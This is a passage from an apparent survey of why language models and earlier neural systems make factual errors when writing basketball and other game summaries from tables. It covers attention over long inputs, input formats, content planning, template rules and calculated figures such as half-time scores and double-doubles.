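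Attention also varies with position, whatever the content. Pei and colleagues describe a well-documented U-shaped pattern in which language models attend more to the beginning and end of an input than to the middle. Ghaffari and colleagues saw this pattern in Gemma-3-4B with 20 or 50 sentences. With 100 sentences, they saw a sharp step instead, perhaps because some of the model's layers attend only to nearby text. The model still found the right sentence in all 30 trials, so uneven attention alone does not cause errors on an easy task.

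### Whether length alone causes errors

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted up to about 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the information and the question in short problems that models usually solve. The problems were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), programming (HumanEval) and a synthetic task called VarSum, which lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite the problem word for word and counted any deviation as a failure.

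Du and colleagues added essays to MMLU problems to lengthen the input to 30,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems exactly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. They report losses of 13.9% to 85% across their experiments, even when the models could retrieve all the information.

They then tried to remove the distraction. Replacing the essays with blank spaces reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. When they moved the information right next to the question and put the spaces before both, losses still reached 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral-7B. Finally, they masked the filler so the model could not attend to it, but kept the positions of the remaining tokens the same. The table gives accuracy without filler and the percentage points lost with 30,000 masked tokens.

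| | Llama-3.1-8B | Points lost | Mistral-7B | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum | 97.0% | 50.0 | 66.0% | 34.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1% | 19.6 | 64.5% | 15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 21.1 | 53.8% | 11.8 |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 50.0 | 34.8% | 7.9 |

Masked tokens add nothing to the softmax denominator, so attention dilution can't explain these losses. If input length did cause them, long inputs also cause errors in some other way. The losses were smaller in larger models. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K, 1 on MMLU and 0 on VarSum, while Gemini 2.0 improved on GSM8K.

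*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a simpler task. Each input contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model has to give the river's code. The word "river" is the key and 4821 is the value. Liu tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, keeping the input length and the statement's position fixed and changing only the surrounding text.

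Four of the five models were at least 96% accurate when the filler was neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence). Liu tested one of these four, Qwen2.5-1.5B, up to 32,000 tokens and the other three up to about 4,000. The fifth model, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 91% at about 2,000 tokens. When the filler was instead statements of the same form about keys drawn at random from 51 nouns, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 11% to 21% accurate at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

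Liu also found that, at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 96% to 99% accurate with the neutral filler visible but only 48% to 54% accurate with it masked. Masking probably lowers accuracy because it leaves a long stretch of missing positions between the statement and the question, a gap that does not occur in training. On this evidence, masking is a poor way to measure how much length reduces accuracy, and Du and colleagues' masking results probably overstate the reduction.

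Blank spaces used as filler may also reduce accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on MMLU questions without filler. With about 4,000 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with blank spaces.

Neither objection affects the losses with ordinary essays. Liu has no comparable result, because the MMLU test with visible text stopped at about 4,000 tokens. The studies also measure different abilities. Liu's models only had to look up a code and repeat it, while Du and colleagues' models had to use the information to solve a problem. Length could make problem-solving worse without affecting simple lookup.

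In Du and colleagues' study, "perfect retrieval" means reciting all 50 variables in order, which only requires a model to copy a block of text from start to finish. In the VarSum task, a model must add three of the variables, so it has to find each one by name, and it could fail at this even if it copies well. VarSum is the closest of the four tasks to reading a box score, and Llama's accuracy on it fell by 59 points with only about 7,000 tokens of essays in the input. Some of that loss could come from picking the wrong variables.

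### How similar a competing record has to be

Almost all of the loss of accuracy in Liu's experiment came from statements that gave a different code for the same key. In inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% when no other statement contained the queried key, and 25% to 52% when at least one did.

If a text gives a river's code as 4821 in one place and 7310 in another, even a perfect reader could only guess which is right. A guess would be right half the time with one rival value and a third of the time with two. The affected inputs typically held a few rival values each, so an accuracy of 25% to 52% is roughly what guessing would give. The 32,000-token inputs had about 50 rival values on average.

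The same problem affects an experiment by Ghaffari and colleagues. They gave Gemma-3-4B a secret code among 50 other sentences and replaced some of those with decoys, which had the same wording but a different number. They report that a single decoy reduced accuracy by about a third. The last column of this table adds the accuracy of a reader who picks one of the codes at random:

| Decoys | Accuracy (15 trials each) | Random choice |
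|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

With so few trials, the model's results are hard to distinguish from guessing. They show that it cannot answer a question with several equally good answers, but they provide little evidence about attention.

Liu measured attention over 126,473 trials. The share of attention on the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the model lost on the right answer, depending on the model, while input length explained 2% to 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost no probability until the share fell to about 0.35, below which the loss rose steeply. This is weaker support for premise 4 than it appears, because among inputs with no rival value, the share explained only 2% to 10% of the variation. The measure seems mainly to separate questions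 with one answer from questions with several. Liu also did not change the attention directly, so the result does not show that a lower share causes the errors.

A fairer test has one correct answer among many similar records. Ghaffari and colleagues built one with 300 records, or about 20,000 tokens. In the hardest condition, every record used the same template to name a fictional character's castle, and only the character's name distinguished one record from another. Asking for one character's castle is much like asking for one player's points in a long table.

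| Other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated objects | 100% | 100% |
| Same fictional world, other facts | 100% | 100% |
| Same template, different names | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Same template and surname | 100% | 98.3% |

The losses are small, and the evidence for them is limited. Claude's 88.9% accuracy reflects four errors in 36 answers, and about a third of all calls to Claude failed. GPT-4.1 made two errors in 60 answers and cited the right record both times. Oddly, records with the same surname did less harm than records with unrelated names, though they should compete more strongly.

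Liu found that statements sharing only the format did almost no harm, but the inputs without a rival value were mostly short. A 512-token input held about 40 statements, and every input of 4,000 tokens or more contained at least one rival value. The two results are therefore compatible, since records with the same format may be harmless in a list of 40 and cause a few errors in a list of 300.

Gao and colleagues used passages on the same topic as the question, after removing any that contained the answer, so their questions were not ambiguous. Accuracy fell steeply when these passages replaced the first 10% of the filler, and much more slowly after that. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, that first 10% caused 58% of the total drop in accuracy. This matches the softmax formula, in which a few high-scoring passages are enough to dominate the denominator.

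Another of their experiments fits that account less well. They started with 131,000 tokens, 20% from passages on the same topic and 80% from random ones, and removed only random passages. The competing text stayed at about 26,000 tokens, so by the formula the right passage's share should have risen only a little. Yet accuracy improved about as much as when they started with mostly competing text and removed that. The results diverged only below 47,000 tokens, when the second method had removed nearly all the competing passages. Length, or the number of random passages, evidently mattered too.

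Longer reasoning does not seem to solve the problem. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that models that reason step by step wrote more but were less accurate when the distracting text was more similar to the question.

### Changing the softmax, or what goes into it

One remedy is to multiply every score by a constant times ln *N* before the softmax, so that the gap grows at the required logarithmic rate. If the constant is chosen so that the gap is 5 with 40 records, it becomes 8.7 with 628 and 11.8 with 5,850, and the needed record's share rises to 0.91 and 0.96 instead of falling to 0.19 and 0.02. But a competing record with an equal score still takes half, because multiplying a gap of zero leaves it at zero.

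Gollapudi and colleagues trained their document-finding model with the scaled softmax. At 10,000 documents, its accuracy rose from 0.2% to about 17%, close to the search model's 20.2%. Adding a learned constant to the denominator, which acts as an artificial attention sink, raised accuracy only to 2.5%. The scaled softmax recovered most of the loss that dilution could explain, but not the much larger loss caused by having more similar documents to choose from.

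Hu and colleagues applied a milder form of scaling to a model they had already trained, and only to positions beyond its training length. This halved the rise in entropy and largely restored retrieval at 32,000 tokens. But accuracy fell when Gao and colleagues sharpened attention in Llama-3.1-8B by dividing all scores by 0.9. They did this at lengths the model was trained to handle, where the rest of the network had adapted to the original scores.

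Sparse attention instead limits how many items can enter the softmax. In one version, Gollapudi and colleagues' model used its middle layers to choose 256 documents and ignored the rest, which raised accuracy at 10,000 documents to 18.8%. But the model still has to choose the right text, which stable attention does not guarantee. Hu and colleagues compared two sparse designs whose entropy hardly changed with length. At 64,000 tokens, one ranked the block with the needed fact first in 98% of cases, while the other did so in only 10% and lost most of its accuracy.

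Bansal and colleagues adjust the model to each input. After the model has processed the text once, they use short stretches of it to train only the query weights, which help determine how much attention each token gives to the others. This can widen the gap in attention between the needed item and the rest. It raised Qwen3-4B's average score by 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points on parts of two long-text benchmarks. They also show why generating more reasoning may not help. Each new token uses the same attention, so the amount of needed information it can carry is limited by how much attention it gives to that information.

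Pei and colleagues change the training instead. Their method raised the share of attention on the content from 13.5% to 41.4%, and accuracy on a test of facts hidden in long stories rose by about 10 to 14 points.

The simplest remedy uses only prompting. Du and colleagues asked the model to recite the relevant information first, then gave it only that text and the question in a new prompt. On GSM8K problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays added, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a test of questions about long collections of documents. The method removes both the length and the competing text, but the model can't use any fact it left out of the recitation. According to Ghaffari and colleagues, selecting records first helps only if the benefit of having fewer competing records outweighs the chance of losing the needed one.

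### What this predicts for a box score

In a table, a cell's key is its entity and type, such as Vučević and points. Most pairs of cells have different keys. Vučević's points and Harris's points share a type, and Vučević's points and rebounds share an entity, but a model that uses both parts of the key can tell them apart. A box score is therefore more like the 300 castle records than the two codes for the same river, so a strong model should make few lookup errors even with 628 records.

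The closest competitors for attention are values of the same statistic over different periods. A table might give a player's points for the first half and for the full game. RotoWire gives each team's points for every quarter as well as the total, and one version of Rebuffel and colleagues' model missed the right score in this case.

Suppose the record for Vučević's full-game points has an attention score 8 higher than each of 626 ordinary records, but only 1 higher than the record for his first-half points. The full-game record gets 0.63 of the attention, the first-half record gets 0.23, and the other 626 records share 0.13. Adding first-half points to a table should therefore cause more errors than adding an equally long column of, say, jersey numbers, and the wrong figures should often be the first-half ones.

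Another test on Gemma-3-4B provides some evidence against even this. Ghaffari and colleagues surrounded the secret code with up to 100 codes that had different labels, such as "backup code", and accuracy stayed at 100%. A clear label next to each number may be enough to prevent confusion. In a plain table, though, the label is a column heading that may be hundreds of tokens away.

Tests on tables have given mixed results. *MMTU* (2025) planted a fact in one cell of 100 real tables, each with at least 50 rows and 50 columns, and asked models to retrieve it. Accuracy quickly fell below 50% once there were more than 25 columns. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) found no such decline when a model had to find and copy one column among up to 60 others. Accuracy was at or near the maximum at most table widths. That task is easier because the answer is in the same column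 in every row and the model sees many completed rows first. *NeedleInATable* (2025) tests separately whether a model can find a cell by its row and column numbers and whether it can find one from a question in ordinary words. Other tests can mix these two skills, but a game summary needs only the second.

Adding columns both lengthens a table and adds competing cells, so these results cannot separate the two causes. The earlier test in which GPT-4o did much worse on a wide table than on a long one comes closer to separating them, because both tables had the same number of cells. If accuracy depended only on the number of cells, it would have been equal on both tables. The wide table was harder, perhaps because each value was further from its row's name and had more neighbours in the same row. Input length is also a poor guide to errors for basketball logs, where Sundararajan and colleagues'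 longest input format produced the fewest errors.

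## How input format and content plans change the number of errors

Developers can also reduce errors by putting the model's input data in a different format, or by choosing the facts first and having the model write from those alone. The best versions of each method have cut errors by more than half, but a shorter input does not seem to be the main reason in either case.

### One game log in three formats

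Sundararajan and colleagues collected play-by-play logs of 30 NBA games from December 2024 and January 2025, with winning margins ranging from three points or fewer to 20 or more. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each wrote one summary of every game from each of three input formats. Both models came out before the season began, so neither is likely to have seen reports of the games in training. One of the researchers marked the errors by hand and found 3,312 in the 180 summaries.

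The formats describe the same plays. In this table, the play is LeBron James's three-pointer in overtime against the Atlanta Hawks:

| Format | How the play appears | Tokens per game |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | "L. James makes 3-pt jump shot from 25 ft", with the score as "127–125" | 13,000 |
| Rows | Separate cells for the full name, team, type of shot, outcome, distance, points and each team's running score, under column headings | 28,000 |
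| JSON | The same fields, nested, with a label beside every value | 70,000–80,000 |

The prompt asked for the four most significant moments in each quarter and told the models not to calculate players' total points. The next table gives the average number of errors per 100 words, with the lowest and highest rates for a single summary in brackets.

| | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 7.05 (5.32–11.88) | 6.04 (4.95–8.33) |
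| Rows | 3.20 (1.61–5.76) | 2.92 (2.24–4.33) |
| JSON | 2.17 (1.32–3.64) | 2.14 (1.06–4.09) |

JSON input cut the error rate by 69% for Llama and 65% for Qwen compared with unstructured text. For both models, even the worst summary written from JSON had a lower error rate than the best one written from unstructured text.

The researchers tested the differences with an analysis of variance that treated format and model as separate factors. Format had a partial eta squared of 0.81, so it accounted for 81% of the variation left after setting aside the other effects, while model had a partial eta squared of only 0.06. In follow-up comparisons, every pair of formats differed significantly, but the two models differed significantly only on unstructured text.

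The models made different kinds of error, though. These are the rates per 100 words over all three formats:

| | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1.82 | 0.93 |
| Name | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Word-objective | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| Word-subjective | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Context | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Not checkable | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Total | 4.29 | 3.82 |

Llama's higher rate of Number errors partly reflects its style. It used about 8 to 12 figures per quarter, compared with Qwen's 5 or 6, and it often calculated scoring runs itself. In one summary it credited the Houston Rockets with a 10–0 run when they had been outscored 7–6. Many Word-objective errors swapped one kind of play for another, such as a layup for a jump shot. Both models also occasionally replaced a lesser-known player with a star. One summary credited LeBron James with baskets that his teammate Dalton Knecht had scored.

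Across all formats, Llama summaries contained an average of 17.5 errors and Qwen summaries 19.3. With JSON input, a summary of average length would contain about nine errors for Llama and eleven for Qwen. Both are still far above the one error per story that Thomson and Reiter suggested as the limit for publication.

### Why the longest format had the fewest errors

JSON did not produce the most errors, even though it is five to six times as long as the unstructured log, so extra tokens were not the main cause of errors. Length may still have caused some errors, but other differences between the formats had a larger effect.

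The comparison with unstructured text involves several of these differences at once. The structured formats include players' full names, whether each shot went in, and which team each running score belongs to. The unstructured log gives the score as an unlabeled pair of numbers that the model has to match to the teams.

Missing first names seem to explain some of the errors. Working from an unstructured log of a game between the Rockets and the Cleveland Cavaliers, Qwen replaced Fred VanVleet and Cam Whitmore with Frank Ntilikina and Christian Wood, who played for neither team. In both cases, the model got only the first initial right. Writing out the names in the log might have prevented such mistakes without changing the format, but the researchers did not test this.

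Rows and JSON are easier to compare because the researchers built both from the same fields. JSON was more than two and a half times as long, yet it led to 1.04 fewer errors per 100 words for Llama and 0.78 fewer for Qwen. The most obvious difference is that JSON repeats the label next to each value, whereas in the rows a column heading may be thousands of tokens away from the number it describes. JSON also nests related fields together, so the labels may not account for the whole gain.

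The result is weaker evidence against attention dilution than it first appears. Much of the extra length in JSON is repeated labels and punctuation, and all three formats contain the same plays, so the experiment added many tokens but no plays that could compete with the right one. A test of dilution would keep the format fixed and add plays.

The choice of format seems to matter less when formats differ only in punctuation. Chiang and colleagues gave gpt-4o-mini the tables of nine badminton matches in four formats and measured relation generation precision. Precision was 98.0% for values separated by commas or by vertical bars, 97.4% for HTML and 92.3% for Markdown. HTML also cost more than three times as much as the comma-separated format. Their method had already split the tables into small pieces, so the model could probably match a value with its heading easily in any of these formats.

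### Choosing the records before writing

A content plan changes the input more drastically, because it removes most of the table. The 2019 planning model by Puduppully and colleagues splits the probability of a text *y*, given a table *r*, into two parts:

$$p(y \mid r) = \sum_z p(z \mid r)\, p(y \mid r, z)$$

Here *z* is a content plan, an ordered list of records. The first factor is the probability of the plan, and the second is the probability of the text given that plan. There are too many possible plans to sum over, so the program searches for a likely plan and then for a likely text based on it.

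Planning begins with a gate that compares each record with all the others and strengthens or weakens its vector accordingly. If a player scored many points, for example, a reporter will probably mention his rebounds too. A pointer network then selects records one at a time. It computes attention weights over the table, as the 2017 copy model does, but uses them to pick one record instead of blending all the records. The chosen record's vector helps determine the next choice.

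The second network reads the selected records in order and writes the text. Its attention and copy mechanism cover only those records. Because the softmax is over so few records, the needed one should get a much larger share of the attention.

The researchers illustrate this with the Boston Celtics' 105–99 win at the Indiana Pacers. The plan starts with the Celtics' city, name and points, followed by the same three records for the Pacers. Two Indiana shooting percentages and Boston's wins and losses come next. The plan then lists Isaiah Thomas's first name, surname, 23 points, five assists, four field goals made and 13 attempted, followed by Kelly Olynyk's name and three of his statistics. While writing about Thomas, the second network can't copy Jeff Teague's 20 points, because Teague isn't in this part of the plan.

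RotoWire contains no plans, so Puduppully and colleagues made them by running a fact-extraction program on the human reports. These plans omit some facts. The human report on this game also says that "He" made 14 of 15 free throws, but the plan leaves out both numbers because the sentence names no player. The writing network therefore trains on reports that contain some numbers missing from their plans, which may teach it to produce numbers without a source.

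Adding both a gate and a planner to the copy model raised precision on development data from 75.1% to 87.5%. The gate alone raised it to 80.6% and the planner alone to 84.9%. In the combined model's summaries, human raters found 0.90 contradicted facts per sentence, down from 1.09 for the best 2017 model, and 4.90 supported facts, up from 3.19. The share of facts that were wrong therefore fell from about a quarter to about a sixth.

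The writing network could still confuse the records in its plan. In a sample summary of the Golden State Warriors' win over the Celtics, it gave the Warriors two win–loss records in one sentence, their own 10–2 and Boston's 6–6. It also wrote that the Celtics other than Thomas and Avery Bradley scored seven points in total, although Terry Rozier alone had 11.

### Planning whole paragraphs

Puduppully and Lapata (2021), in *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning*, planned summaries by paragraph instead of by record. About 92% of the paragraphs in RotoWire are about one player or a pair of players, sometimes with their teams. The program lists these possible subjects, and a pointer network selects and orders some of them. For each chosen player, the writing network then receives every statistic in a fixed sequence, with a label before each value. An average RotoWire plan has about 11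 paragraphs.

Puduppully, Fu and Lapata (2022), in *Data-to-text Generation with Variational Sequential Planning*, alternated between planning and writing. Their model selects a subject, writes that paragraph, and uses the text so far to help choose the next subject:

$$p(y, z \mid \mathcal{E}) = \prod_t p(z^t \mid y^{<t}, z^{<t}, \mathcal{E})\; p(y^t \mid y^{<t}, z^{1:t}, \mathcal{E})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of possible paragraph subjects, $z^t$ is the subject chosen for paragraph $t$, and $y^t$ is the paragraph itself. While writing a paragraph, the network attends only to the records for that paragraph and receives earlier paragraphs as a summary vector.

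The table compares these models on RotoWire. A program counted the Number and Name errors per text, and human raters counted contradicted facts in sentences from 20 games. The copy model is an improved version of the 2017 one.

| | Precision | Number errors | Name errors | Contradicted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy model | 82.6% | 8.11 | 8.29 | 0.91 |
| Record planning (2019) | 87.6% | 7.89 | 7.76 | – |
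| Hierarchical encoder (2020) | 89.5% | 6.20 | 8.39 | 0.67 |
| Macro planning (2021) | 97.6% | 2.57 | 4.60 | 0.27 |
| Sequential planning (2022) | 97.6% | 2.70 | 6.56 | 0.17 |
| Templates | 99.9% | 0.08 | 3.05 | 0.08 |
| Human writers | – | – | – | 0.07 |

The program's counts are better for ranking the systems than for judging how many errors each one made. It counted 6.20 Number errors per text for the hierarchical encoder, while Thomson and Reiter's annotators found 4.67 in their sample. Planning by paragraph greatly reduced errors by all three measures.

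These results also suggest that the improvement did not come from having fewer records to read. A macro plan has about 11 paragraphs and two dozen statistics for each player, so it probably contains over 200 values. That is several times as many as in a plan made of single records, yet precision was ten points higher with the macro plan. Sequential planning cuts the input further, to one paragraph's records at a time, but this did not change precision on RotoWire and raised it only from 94.4% to 95.9% on baseball reports.

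Puduppully and Lapata also tested a shorter input without a plan, giving the same kind of writing network only the two teams and the four best players, in a fixed order. The network's precision on RotoWire was 81.3%, slightly below that of the copy model with the full table. On baseball, a similar version with selected plays reached 92.7%, much closer to the precision of macro planning.

A better explanation may be that planning matches the input to the text during training. The researchers built each training plan from the human report, so if the reporter wrote about a substitute, his records were in the input. A network that receives only the four best players' records does not have the substitute's points in its input, but training still rewards it for writing them. Grouping and labelling each player's statistics probably also helped, as labels seem to have done in the JSON logs.

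Long plans still led to errors in baseball summaries. One macro-planned summary said that Brandon Moss drove in a run against the pitcher Alan Embree, when the pitcher was Joe Blanton. Embree pitched in the next play of the same half-inning. Puduppully and Lapata blame attention spreading over a long plan, but they did not measure the attention weights, and the model may just as easily have confused neighbouring records. In basketball, they attribute most errors to poor handling of numbers. One summary gave the Los Angeles Lakers 30% shooting from three-point range instead of 24%, apparently copying the Utah Jazz's figure.

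The sequential model made more Name errors than the macro model because it described both teams' next games, while the macro model usually described only one team's. Most of the Name errors were about these games, which are not in the input.

### What happens when the plan is wrong

One objection to planning is that the writing network can't correct a bad plan. If the planner leaves out the decisive player, the writing network doesn't receive his statistics, whereas a network that takes the whole table as input could still use them.

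In reply, a bad choice of facts need not make the text false. Each entry in a plan points to a real record, so a poor plan should lead to a true report about the wrong things. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by replacing the planner's output with plans extracted from the human reports for the same games:

| | Predicted plan | Plan from the human report |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 87.5% | 89.2% |
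| Share of the text's facts also in the human report | 33.5% | 88.5% |
| Share of the human report's facts also in the text | 51.2% | 85.8% |

The better plans greatly changed which facts the summaries included but barely changed how accurately they stated them, so most of the false statements must have come from the writing step. That step also followed the plan fairly closely, covering over 93% of the planned facts.

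In their 2022 paper, Puduppully and colleagues tested a version of the sequential model that chooses the subject of each paragraph at random. Its precision fell from 97.6% to 80.2% on basketball and from 95.9% to 90.9% on baseball. Even a plan made of real records, as these were, can make a network write falsehoods if the plan is bad enough. This may be because random choices often fall on players who did little in the game, and the network has seen few paragraphs about such players.

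Planning everything in advance also worked poorly when training data was scarce. With a tenth of the RotoWire training set, macro planning had a precision of 47.1%, compared with 92.1% for sequential planning. On a German version with 242 training reports, the figures were 49.7% and 91.8%. The researchers suggest that the macro model needs more data because it must learn which part of a long plan belongs to which paragraph.

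A content plan also cannot supply facts that the table lacks. *Neural Data-to-Text Generation with Dynamic Content Planning* (2020) describes another successor to the 2019 planner. Human judges mostly preferred the new model's texts, but it still made mistakes where the input lacked the necessary background.

A practical advantage of a plan is that people can read and edit it before the system writes anything, for example by removing a player or changing the order. The macro-planning model can also write from a plan made entirely by hand.

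### Language models that plan

A prompted language model can choose which facts to include without being trained on examples of plans. In the Tree-of-Text method of Chiang and colleagues, gpt-4o-mini receives the tables and a list of operations, such as selecting rows, filtering, sorting and counting. It chooses up to five operations, and a Python program carries them out. Each result is a smaller table, which the model can divide again, to a depth of five levels. The model then writes short passages and merges them.

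Three people compared the reports with the tables and counted the facts that the tables contradicted. The averages below include two other ways of prompting the same model. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model reason step by step before it writes, and Chain-of-Table has it first transform the table through a series of operations.

| | Basketball | Baseball | Badminton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 2.11 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
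| Chain-of-Table | 0.56 | 0.89 | 2.11 |
| Tree-of-Text | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Human reports | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

On basketball, Tree-of-Text matched the human reports, but the sample is very small. All these averages are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that each is based on nine judgements, although the paper describes ten matches per sport and three annotators.

The automatic measure shows a smaller benefit. Compared with writing the report in one step, Tree-of-Text raised precision from 94.1% to 95.1% on basketball and lowered it from 87.7% to 87.0% on baseball. Precision rose greatly only on badminton, from 82.7% to 95.8%. The basketball reports also contained fewer facts, 35 instead of 47, so there were fewer chances to make a mistake.

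In one example, Akane Yamaguchi beat Chen Yufei 21–11, 21–13 at badminton. Chain-of-Table's summary contained seven errors, including a score of 21–17 for the second set. Tree-of-Text's summary had both scores right but credited Yamaguchi with winning 16 rallies in the first set instead of 21, the number she must have won because every rally is worth a point.

As with the 2019 planner, the planning tools affected the choice of facts more than their accuracy. On nine badminton matches, removing any one table operation left precision at 98% or higher but reduced the overlap with the human reporter's facts. However, precision fell to 88% when the researchers limited the tree to three levels and three branches.

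Song and colleagues used smaller tables for training instead. They started with 100 inputs in each of five domains, including ice hockey, and had no human-written texts. A program selected subsets of the values in each input, and a large model described each subset. This produced 25,500 examples for ice hockey, and they added the same number of altered versions. In all five domains, small models trained on these texts made fewer errors than models of the same size that were only prompted or were trained on another data-to-text corpus. Two language models counted the errors. Collecting five times as many real inputs helped less than splitting the original ones into subsets.

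Sundararajan and colleagues still provide the most detailed recent hand count of errors in game summaries. None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026.

### Templates and rules written by language models

Template systems remain the most accurate in these comparisons because the program looks up every figure by name. In the 2022 evaluation, raters found about as few contradictions in template texts as in human-written ones. The 3.05 Name errors per template text probably come mostly from the closing line, which always names the same two opponents.

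Readers disliked the template summaries, which scored −55 for coherence on the scale from −100 to +100, while sequential planning scored 21 and human reports 41. The templates always describe the highest scorers, even when someone else decided the game, and they can't combine related facts in one sentence. Better rules could fix both problems, but they are slow to write.

Language models may reduce that cost by writing the rules. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025) sets out a procedure for this:

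1. The language model receives some facts, as triples of subject, relation and object, with a human-written description of them. It writes Python code to produce such a description, which should also work for other subjects and objects.
2. A program runs the code. It accepts the rule if the code finishes in time without an error and the output is close enough to the human text.
3. Otherwise, the language model sees the faulty output or error message and tries to correct the code. If that fails, the process starts again.

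The finished system runs without the language model, and a person can read and edit its rules. *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) extends the idea by having language-model agents write a whole generator. The generator ran much faster than neural models and produced fewer unsupported statements, but its texts were less fluent. It could still produce false statements, and the paper recommends thorough testing before use.

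The acceptance test in the first procedure could let an error through because it measures closeness by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. If a rule printed 24 points instead of 25, its output would differ from the human text by one character, while a correct sentence in different words might differ by dozens. For a box score, developers would also need to check that each number came from the intended cell, which is easy when the code specifies the cell.

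## Numbers that must be calculated

Clear labels and content plans help a model take the right figure from a table, but some figures in a game report are not in the table. The writer has to work out a half-time score, a winning margin or a double-double from other values.

Whether a number needs calculating depends on the table. Land of Basketball's *Game Stats* gives the points each team scored in each quarter of the Orlando–Detroit game: 28, 21, 29 and 29 for Orlando, and 28, 24, 24 and 17 for Detroit. With that layout, which RotoWire also uses, a writer has to add the first two quarters to get the half-time score. Fox Sports' *Orlando Magic vs. Detroit Pistons* gives the running score instead, so Orlando's row reads 28, 49, 78 and 107. A writer can copy the half-time score from that row, but has to subtract 78 from 107 to get the fourth-quarter points.

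Calculated facts are a minority in game reports. *Operations Guided Neural Networks for High Fidelity Data-To-Text Generation* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2018) labelled the facts in 20 RotoWire reports by hand. Of these, 61.2% appeared directly in the data, another 11.7% could be derived from it, and the remaining 27.1% had no basis in it. In short headlines about NBA games, 29.1% of the facts could be derived. Calculated facts include some of the most important ones, such as who won. The table has no cell for the winner, so a system must compare 107 with 93 to state that Orlando beat Detroit.

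### Phrases as operations

Many stock phrases of sports reporting stand for a short sequence of operations on the table:

| Phrase | Operations | Result for Orlando–Detroit |
|---|---|---|
| Half-time score | Add each team's first two quarters | Orlando 49, Detroit 52 |
| "Out-scored" | Compare the teams' points for one period | Orlando in the fourth quarter, 29–17 |
| "Led the team" in scoring | Take one team's players and find the highest total | Vučević with 25, Butler with 20 |
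| "Double-double" | Count a player's categories at ten or more, and check that there are exactly two | Vučević and Drummond |
| "The only other player in double figures" | List the team's players with ten or more points, remove those already mentioned, and check that one is left | Depends on the text so far |
| A winning streak | Put the team's games in date order and count back to the last defeat | Needs other games |

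Adding the points from the first two quarters gives a half-time score of 49 for Orlando (28 + 21) and 52 for Detroit (28 + 24). Detroit led at half-time but lost the game by 14 points, so a writer who assumed that the winners had been ahead at half-time would be wrong.

For a double-double, let $x_{p,c}$ be player *p*'s total in category *c* (points, rebounds, assists, steals or blocks). The number of categories at ten or more is

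$$D(p) = \sum_{c} \mathbf{1}[x_{p,c} \ge 10]$$

where the bold 1 equals one if the condition holds and zero if it does not. Vučević's totals are 25, 14, 3, 0 and 0, so *D* is 2 and he has a double-double. Drummond also qualifies, with 12 points and 10 rebounds. Fournier's 14 points and eight assists give a *D* of only 1. If *D* is 3, the correct term is "triple-double".

"The only other" is harder because it depends on the text as well as the table. Four Detroit players scored ten or more: Butler (20), Brandon Jennings (18), Drummond (12) and Kentavious Caldwell-Pope (10). A report can correctly call Caldwell-Pope the only other Piston in double figures if it has already covered the first three, but not if it has left out Drummond. Thomson and Reiter point out that a system must check the player's own points and team, find every teammate who also reached ten, and confirm that the text has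 mentioned them all. Such clauses account for 14 of the 84 errors that every automatic checker missed in their 2021 competition.

Other phrases need more data than a box score contains. eDraft's *Magic 107, Pistons 93*, a recap of the same game, reports that Channing Frye scored all his 12 points in the second half, which a writer could work out only from the play-by-play log. It also reports that Detroit had lost five of its last six games, which a writer couldn't work out from the Pistons' record of three wins and eight losses because the record doesn't give the order of the results.

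### Learning the phrase without the operation

A network trained to predict the next word can learn where "double-double" usually appears without learning to count categories. Suppose that, after the words "finished with a", reporters write "double-double" nine times for every "triple-double". A model that ignores the table and always gives these two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average training loss of

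$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.33$$

on that word. Perfect counting would reduce this to zero, but the saving applies to only one or two words in a 337-word report. The model can also get part of it more cheaply. A centre's name, or a mention of rebounds earlier in the sentence, makes a double-double more likely without any counting. These shortcuts work for most players and fail for some, which fits the 23 wrong uses of "double-double" in Thomson and Reiter's 60 annotated texts.

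In one example, a summary says that the Brooklyn Nets made a quick start by "out-scoring the Kings 28-28 right away in the first quarter". Both numbers are right, but the verb is wrong because the quarter was tied. The model wrote the verb before the numbers, and it had learned from human reports that two quarter scores usually follow that verb. A reporter would compare the scores before writing "out-scoring", but the model could reproduce the word order without comparing them. The first quarter in Detroit also ended 28–28, so the same sentence would have been false there too.

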